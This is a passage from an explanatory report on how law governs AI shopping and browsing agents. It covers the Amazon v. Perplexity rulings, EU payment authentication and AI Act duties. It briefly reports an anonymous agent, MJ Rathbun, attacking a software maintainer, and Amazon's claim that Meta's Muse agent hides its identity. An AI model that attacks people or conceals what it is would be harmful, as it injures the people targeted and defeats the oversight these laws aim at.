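Judge Maxine Chesney sided with Amazon on 9 March 2026, although she considered the question close. She found strong evidence that Perplexity entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon" (Digital Commerce 360, 2026). Her preliminary injunction, a temporary order while the case continued, barred Perplexity from using agents on Amazon's systems and required it to destroy the data they had collected. The order never took effect because the appeals court suspended it first (Ballard Spahr, 2026).

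In *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State, Federal Law* (2026), the law firm Cooley noted an important objection to this ruling, that it is debatable whether a website's terms should override a customer's decision to let an agent use the customer's own account. Civil liberties groups took Perplexity's side on appeal. One of them, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), filed a joint brief with Mozilla and others.

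The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California and other western states, reversed the decision on 4 August. According to Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, the judges traced how Comet works. It runs on the user's computer, and only the browser contacts Amazon. The assistant sends pictures of the page to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions. The court concluded that the user accesses Amazon with the assistant's help. The assistant could not itself gain access, because "the CFAA contemplates access by a person" and the assistant is a tool.

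The judges also worried that Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary users to criminal liability for helping an agent access their own accounts. Courts generally read an ambiguous criminal law in the defendant's favour. Judge Milan Smith wrote that an injunction would also "impair consumer choice", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

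In August, Amazon asked the court to reconsider, as MediaPost reported in *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban* (2026). The court refused on 10 September, in its latest ruling in the case.

#### What the ruling leaves open

The Ninth Circuit ruled only on what counts as "access" under the two hacking laws, based on the evidence available at an early stage of the case. It did not decide that agents may conceal what they are. A footnote preserves Amazon's ability to regulate access through its terms of service, as the law professor Eric Goldman points out in comments on McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*. Goldman also asks whether Amazon might pursue users instead of Perplexity, if users are the ones entering the site.

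The result also depends on how Comet works. Wilson Sonsini advises companies to avoid direct connections between their own computers and the sites their agents visit. An agent running in a remote browser on its operator's servers would make such a connection, so a court might decide that case differently even if the user had given the same permission.

Amazon has since turned to contract law. On 20 September it began blocking Muse, Meta's agent, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from the service (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). Amazon says Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' credentials, though Meta said at launch that Muse cannot see people's passwords. The next day, Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the Ninth Circuit. The accusation could matter a great deal if it concerns how Comet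 communicates with Amazon, because the ruling depended on that.

For now, a user's permission is probably enough to keep a company like Perplexity from violating the CFAA in the Ninth Circuit, but it does not oblige a site to admit the agent. EU payment law offers a compromise that lets customers choose their software and lets banks know when it is acting for them. With a customer's consent, a licensed service may see the customer's bank account or start payments from it, and the bank can refuse access only for good reasons, such as suspected fraud. But the service must identify itself to the bank.

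To a website, an agent with all of a user's passwords and login data is "basically the user," according to the technology blog Educated Guesswork. The Ninth Circuit reached a similar legal result by treating the user as the one who accesses the account. If a court applied that reasoning to Ana's project, Ben would be the one who accessed the site when his agent approved her change, even if he had not read the code.

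### Duties on operators and evidence for overseers

Most of these laws place duties on companies that authorities can identify. They can work well for an employer, lender or chatbot provider, because a regulator can demand its records and fine it. Breaches of Articles 26 and 50 of the AI Act can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. The threat of a fine has little effect on an operator nobody can find, such as the anonymous person behind MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked a software maintainer.

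Even when the operator is honest, the people who need the evidence often don't hold it. Under Article 26 of the AI Act, the organisation using a high-risk system keeps the system's logs, and the people who receive the results have no general right to inspect them. The Act's duties for users also exclude individuals acting for purely personal, non-professional purposes, so a hobbyist whose agent joins a volunteer project might have no duty under Article 26 to keep logs.

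California's bot law is hard to enforce for a different reason. A prosecutor must prove that the operator intended to mislead someone, which usually requires finding the operator and learning what they wanted. An investigation can take years, as New York's inquiry into the net neutrality comments did, but people relying on a signal may have to act the same day.

A disclosure law can get more agents to identify themselves, but a missing disclosure, like a missing bot flag, is weak evidence that a person is acting.

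Strong customer authentication gives better protection against unknown operators because whoever wants a payment to go through must supply the required evidence, and the bank can refuse the payment until they do. The bank does not need to know beforehand whether a person or an agent prepared the order, or whether the operator intends to comply with the law. The protection is imperfect, since some payments are exempt and a customer may hand over everything needed to authenticate.
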